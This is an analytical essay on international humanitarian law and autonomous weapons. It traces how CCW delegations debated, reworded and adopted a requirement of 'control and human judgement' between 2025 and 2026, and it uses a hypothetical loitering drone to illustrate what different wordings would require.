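Whether her original decision was lawful depends on what she could foresee. If no one had any reason to expect an evacuation, she may have complied with the proportionality clause even though the later strike would be clearly disproportionate. If talks about an evacuation were already under way, she should have taken them into account. She would also find it hard to explain why the drone needed to stay active for five days when the column it was meant for was due within one.

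By the third day, her headquarters knows about the evacuation. It has become apparent, without anyone watching the drone's video, that a strike on that road could be disproportionate. If the drone has a working link, she must switch it off. In this version, the law doesn't require a person at a screen, but someone has to remember that the drone is there, realize that the news affects it and be able to reach it. An operator who watched the video all day but hadn't heard about the agreement might be less useful.

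The result is different if there is no agreement and a family drives onto the closed road to escape the fighting. Headquarters would have no report of this, so only a person watching the road, directly or through the drone's pictures, could notice the car beside the carrier in time. Human Rights Watch would presumably object to relying on a four-day-old judgement. In the view of Germany and the United States, the absence of a supervisor would not be unlawful in itself, and the question would be whether the commander had taken feasible precautions.

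If the drone has no link, she can't cancel the attack. She might still ask the organisers to delay the convoy until the drone shuts down, though this would reveal the drone's location. A court would probably look most closely at whether she could have decided differently earlier, such as by using a drone with a link or setting the timer to one day.

States have previously regulated weapons that stay active after their users stop watching them. According to the ICRC, a 1907 treaty required automatic contact mines at sea to be designed to become harmless when their users lost control of them. The CCW's amended protocol of 1996 called for measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines remain active. States wrote these rules specifically for mines, perhaps because they did not think the general law was clear enough. But the rules may also just spell out what the general law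 already implied, so both sides can cite them in the debate over whether that law requires supervision.

### What depends on feasibility

Some rules apply whatever the weapon or equipment. A commander who learns that a strike would be unlawful must stop it if she can. She may not use a weapon whose effects she can't limit as the law requires, and she is responsible for the decision to use any autonomous weapon, even though software chooses the target. But the law has no general rule that someone must watch every autonomous weapon until it strikes.

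Between these points, the answer depends mostly on what is "feasible". The usual definition, given by the ICRC, is what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A video link to a drone is usually feasible over a quiet road in clear weather, but may not be under heavy jamming or if the drone's signal would lead enemy artillery to its operator. The same drone may therefore need a supervisor in some attacks but not in others.

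Feasibility also depends on which weapons a force owns, and Article 57 is less helpful on that point. A commander can choose only among the weapons she has, and if none of them has a link, she can't supervise them during an attack. Another article of the protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and the ICRC argues that a rigorous review should already impose many of the limits it wants. But the review is about whether the law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. A drone without a link could pass if the reviewers expected forces to use it only for short flights over empty ground. The commander would then have to keep to those conditions, and if the road below the hill was likely to reopen, she might not be allowed to use the drone.

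## Why states disagreed about supervision, and what they adopted

Because Article 57 leaves so much to what is feasible, a clearer rule on supervision would have to come from governments. In May 2025 the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. He also asked whether people could sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon starts selecting targets. Delegations gave fairly similar answers, but 16 months later they were still arguing about how to word a paragraph on control.

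### The answers of May 2025

Varella (2025) recorded governments' answers in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, and none of those governments asked for constant direct control. Germany, Australia, Brazil and France said direct control is not always necessary. Russia listed indirect methods, such as limits on targets, duration and area, along with testing and timely deactivation. It insisted that each state should choose its own methods.

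Austria gave the strictest answer. It said that control is always needed, both when engineers develop a weapon and when the weapon engages a target, although how much depends on context. It also disputed the chair's suggestion that indirect control comes earlier, saying that "indirect" describes the quality of the control rather than its timing.

Human Rights Watch thought the question was hard to answer until someone defined direct and indirect control. The chair's background paper implied that a kill switch is direct control and that preset limits are indirect control, but left unclear whether other kinds exist. The complaint was fair, because a supervisor who narrows a drone's search area while it is flying could be exercising either.

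Delegations disagreed much more about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the chair had put in his draft. Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the ICRC supported it, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia called the phrase subjective and said it had no general relation to international law. The US objected to treating judgement and control as a single standard, arguing that states would interpret it differently. It preferred to set out the existing rules and specific measures for implementing them. South Korea wanted at least a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed. Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice.

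### How the wording changed

The phrase was already a compromise. Sweden and Belgium reminded the group in September 2026 that they had originally wanted "meaningful human control", according to United Nations transcripts. "Context-appropriate" allowed human involvement to vary with the weapon and the mission, while "human" still applied to both judgement and control.

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 kept the phrase on human judgement and control. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair had by then moved it from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. This suited governments that denied that the phrase reflected existing law. At the March 2026 session, however, several states pressed for binding language requiring such judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to the Lieber Institute's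 *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

By the last session, "context-appropriate" no longer appeared in the control paragraph, and a separate paragraph listed factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. The chair's July draft called for "human judgement and control" and added that this did not imply constant direct human control. In August he suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement", removing the sentence about constant control, and adding a sentence under which human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. He presented the three changes as a package and intended the new sentence to balance the reversal.

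| Change | What it offered, and to whom | Who was dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful" | Flexibility, for states that did not want one level of control for every weapon | Israel, Russia and the United States |
| Constant direct human control "not implied" | Reassurance for Türkiye, China and others | Sri Lanka, which wanted continuous oversight |
| "Control and human judgement" | Room for technical controls, which the US, the UK and Israel wanted | Egypt, Pakistan, Norway, Portugal and others |
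| Control exercised "directly or indirectly" by human beings | Recognition of limits set before launch, with people still named as the ones in control | Sri Lanka |
| People must determine that the use will comply with IHL | An explicit human judgement, for states worried by the reversal | The US, Israel and Russia, and for opposite reasons Norway and Pakistan |

The chair explained the reversal by saying that some delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". Israel, one of those delegations, told the group that coupling the two words makes it easy to read them as ongoing human control over the weapon's operation, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. The UK argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that a force may need. The US said that armed forces have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these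 controls carry out human judgements.

Egypt worried that putting control before judgement would make judgement an afterthought. It argued that judgement determines what IHL requires and control puts that into effect, so a text that began with control might let a system pass because of its technical controls alone. New Zealand feared that the new order would put more weight on supervisory control, although people also need to exercise judgement in legal and operational decisions. Pakistan and Portugal were more concerned that the word "human" was missing before "control". Pakistan said that if only judgement is explicitly human, someone could conclude that a machine may control itself.

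The order of the words seems to matter less than the objectors suggested, as long as another sentence makes clear that human beings exercise control. Germany also said it cared more about the content of the paragraphs than the order. Japan agreed with the African group that judgement comes before control, but supported the reversal anyway. New Zealand was willing to accept the new order as part of a wider package, and Mexico would accept it only together with wording that Ireland had proposed.

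Few states were satisfied with the requirement to determine legality. The US objected that existing law does not require such a determination. Israel thought the wording could require a human determination for each use, which it considered incompatible with indirect control. Russia asked who would decide whether people had predicted the effects correctly, and wanted to remove the reference to anticipated effects.

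Norway and Pakistan thought the same clause required too little. Pakistan pointed to the words "provided they determine", which could mean that the paragraph requires only a determination. A state could then meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. New Zealand wanted to require that the use be "carried out in compliance" with IHL, so that the obligation would continue after the determination.

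### Ireland's proposal

Ireland offered an alternative on the morning of 1 September. It accepted the reversed phrase, restored the sentence about constant control, and kept "directly or indirectly". It added a new requirement that people, however they exercise control, retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL in the circumstances of its use. They would also have to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment", and this would apply "throughout the operation of the system".

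The drone that waits on a hilltop for an armoured vehicle shows the difference. Suppose it has no radio link, and its commander decides at launch that an attack on the closed road below will be lawful. Under the chair's August wording, she could argue that she had exercised control indirectly by setting the target type, the area and the time limit. If she learns three days later that civilians are using the road, she can form a new judgement but cannot act on it. Ireland's wording would probably rule out using the drone this way. If the drone had a working link, she could leave it unwatched and still meet the requirement, as long as she could reach it when she needed to.

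Ireland said that existing state practice already provides this retained capacity. Its purpose was to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely". Ireland also wanted the accompanying measures to be mandatory because, after the reversal, the text would otherwise do little more than restate international humanitarian law.

Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Colombia and Pakistan supported the proposal, and Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand, Denmark and Peru responded favourably. France, which could also accept the chair's text, found several parts promising, including the idea that a commander acts on the judgement she has made.

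Germany also liked most of the wording, but wanted to end the sentence before "throughout the operation of the system". It thought those words could imply constant direct control or oversight, which IHL does not require, and would therefore contradict the sentence ruling this out. Finland shared the concern and pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which no one can abort the attack. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds and a person probably cannot intervene meaningfully.

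Norway answered that it did not read the wording as a demand for constant control. In its view, when the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. It proposed making this explicit by adding "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Norway based this on the duty of constant care in Article 57, which it understands to require such reassessment.

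Germany's cut would have removed most of what Ireland wanted. If the text did not refer to time, a commander could say that she gave effect to her judgement by setting a search area before launch. Norway's wording would have kept the reference to time and made it clearer that people need not watch continuously. It would still have needed an exception for Finland's point of no return.

Austria was willing to work with Ireland's proposal but said it could not accept any wording that suggested a one-off authorisation beforehand would be enough. It accepted that direct control need not be constant, but wanted the paragraph to mention changing circumstances and reassessment explicitly.

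That afternoon the US countered with a separate measure, under which people would, "to the extent feasible", redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene in its operation, as the rules on attacks require. Its delegate said this built on language the group had agreed in 2019. The US presented the measure as a response to Ireland's worry about long gaps between judgement and strike, but said that intervention is sometimes not feasible.

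Even before this offer, Pakistan had said that the two sides were perhaps closer than they believed, and had welcomed a US suggestion from that morning that people should give effect to their judgements. Pakistan explained that the remaining difference was between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A careful commander might satisfy the US even if her weapon left her unable to intervene. If a force buys a munition without a data link, calling it back is not feasible, so the US measure would require little. Ireland's wording would require the force to provide some means of acting or to use the munition differently.

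### Why they disagreed

States disagreed partly because they understood "control" differently. Varella reports that at the 2025 consultation, South Africa associated control with direct operation of the weapon and judgement with the decision to authorise its use. Australia counted testing and preset parameters as control. Germany thought that control already includes some judgement, and China told the group in 2026 that judgement is embedded in control. When a text requires "human control", one delegation could therefore think of a person with a video link and another of a test programme completed years earlier.

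Clearer definitions would not have resolved the disagreement. Ireland's text stated that control need not be constant or direct, but Israel still had "serious concerns" about it. Israel wanted the paragraph to prescribe only the legal outcome, not a decision-making process.

Existing defensive weapons gave states a practical reason to resist a strict supervision rule. Singapore's air-defence example is a good argument against requiring the ability to stop every shot, but a weaker one against requiring the ability to end the operation, since a crew can usually switch off an automatic gun between attacks. The example also has little relevance to a drone that searches for vehicles for six hours.

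Unreliable links played a surprisingly small part in the argument over the control paragraph. Türkiye raised jamming and cyber attacks on 1 September, but in connection with changes to a weapon's parameters. Germany, Finland and Singapore did not mention jamming when they objected to Ireland's wording. Yet jamming may be the best practical objection to that wording, because a force that started with a working link would lose the required capacity as soon as an enemy cut the link.

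Many more statements expressed fear of a new legal standard. The US said it could not support a standard of control and judgement derived from IHL that would require a set of measures. Israel wanted the text to reflect that these concepts are not rules in themselves, and Czechia and Australia also treated them as ways to comply with existing law. In 2025, Australia and the UK agreed with the US that IHL does not expressly require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but both still supported the phrase.

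The prospect of a treaty made the wording matter more. By August 2026, over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Any phrase a government accepted as guidance might therefore become an obligation in a draft treaty. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States were among those opposing new binding instruments, arguing that existing law is sufficient. Their opposition gave them a reason to dispute wording they might otherwise have tolerated.

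Russia and China were also concerned about who would decide what control involves. Russia said that people must exercise control and judgement over these weapons, but that each state should determine the methods. It proposed that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly in accordance with applicable IHL", and its proposal did not cover how they should assess an attack. China called human control the core of the paragraph and was willing to return to "human judgement and control", the word order that Egypt and Pakistan preferred. It also wanted to keep the assurance that control need not be constant. It objected to detailed wording on legal assessments because it considered legal obligations an internal matter without a uniform standard. Both governments could therefore support human control in principle without committing to much supervision.

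Some states distrusted one-off approval, and clearer wording could do less to resolve this disagreement than the others. Governments could agree on every definition and still disagree about a weapon that no one can recall. Switzerland said that a prior assessment by people is not sufficient by itself, and that forces must implement the necessary measures. Cameroon did not want control to be merely an act at the moment of launch. But Czechia thought that people could exercise the relevant judgement during testing, legal review and preparation, and need not do so just before each engagement. Israel also included design, planning and activation among the ways to exercise judgement.

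Sri Lanka came closest to demanding real-time supervision. It called "indirect" control a dangerous loophole that would let machines attack without active human supervision, and argued that a lack of continuous oversight undermines distinction and precaution. But it acknowledged the practical difficulties of operations and welcomed attempts at a compromise. By then, the main dispute was about the ability to intervene, which does not require constant watching.

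### What the group adopted

Delegations did much of the remaining bargaining in informal meetings. They discussed the control paragraph on Wednesday evening, 2 September, and the chair circulated a revised draft of the report the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript, he said many could accept the paragraph but some still had concerns. He then sent all the paragraphs on human involvement to another informal meeting that night. UNODA lists no formal session for Friday morning.

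States also disagreed about which law human control should help uphold. The US, Türkiye, India and Israel feared that a reference to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" would bring in bodies of law that do not regulate attacks, while Brazil, Portugal and Norway preferred that broader wording. The chair settled the argument in the revised draft by using language from the CCW preamble, which refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. Switzerland had said it could accept this language, and Norway thought it meant much the same as the earlier version.

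The paragraph numbers changed as the chair cut and rearranged the text, so the same number can refer to different provisions. After the chair deleted an earlier paragraph, the control requirement moved from paragraph 36 to 35 in the draft of 3 September, and the measures moved from 38 to 37 the same day. By Friday, Türkiye was citing the rule on changes to mission parameters as 36(d), which suggests that the measures had moved again, to paragraph 36, while the control requirement stayed in 35.

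According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, contains a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". He added that the report includes "a specification of how such control and human judgment is exercised". The final report therefore kept the reversed phrase. His description does not mention a capacity to intervene throughout the operation or make clear whether people may rely on a single judgement before launch.

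Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. She added that no one should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and do not prejudge the nature of any future instrument.

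The chair agreed to include Türkiye's statement in the record, and no other delegation responded when he invited further comments, but that does not make it the group's agreed interpretation. Austria, for example, could accept that control need not be constant and still maintain that people must be able to reassess an attack. Türkiye's statement rules out requiring a permanent operator, which few governments had asked for, and leaves open whether a force must keep some means of stopping the weapon.

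States that wanted stricter rules accepted the result without much enthusiasm. Switzerland called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis for moving forward, and Belgium said that "the only way to build from here is up". The following week, Austria told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but considered the common understanding on core elements a real achievement.

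### The Review Conference

Before the Review Conference, delegations disagreed about what should follow the report. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol to the CCW based on the agreed elements. It believed another mandate for discussion would not resolve the issues the group had left open.

Russia told the preparatory committee that the group should remain a forum for discussion, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Türkiye had already gone further on 4 September, saying that the group's work should neither lead to a legally binding instrument nor provide the basis for one. The US also opposed new binding rules, although it told the group on 3 September that the draft seemed a robust enough basis for advancing the discussion. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, and the UK asked for one that would build on the report and have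 broad support. Neither explicitly called for treaty negotiations at that meeting.

Because the conference decides by consensus, one opposing state can block a treaty mandate. The November conference gave the group two more years and left the legal form of an instrument undecided.

Such an instrument could be a protocol, a political declaration or something else. A protocol could make control and human judgement a legal duty, but only for states that agreed to be bound by it. A declaration would leave the duty in existing IHL, where Türkiye says it already is. Whatever the instrument's form, delegations would have to return to Ireland's question of whether people must be able to act on a new judgement after launch, because designers need to know whether to give a weapon a communications link.
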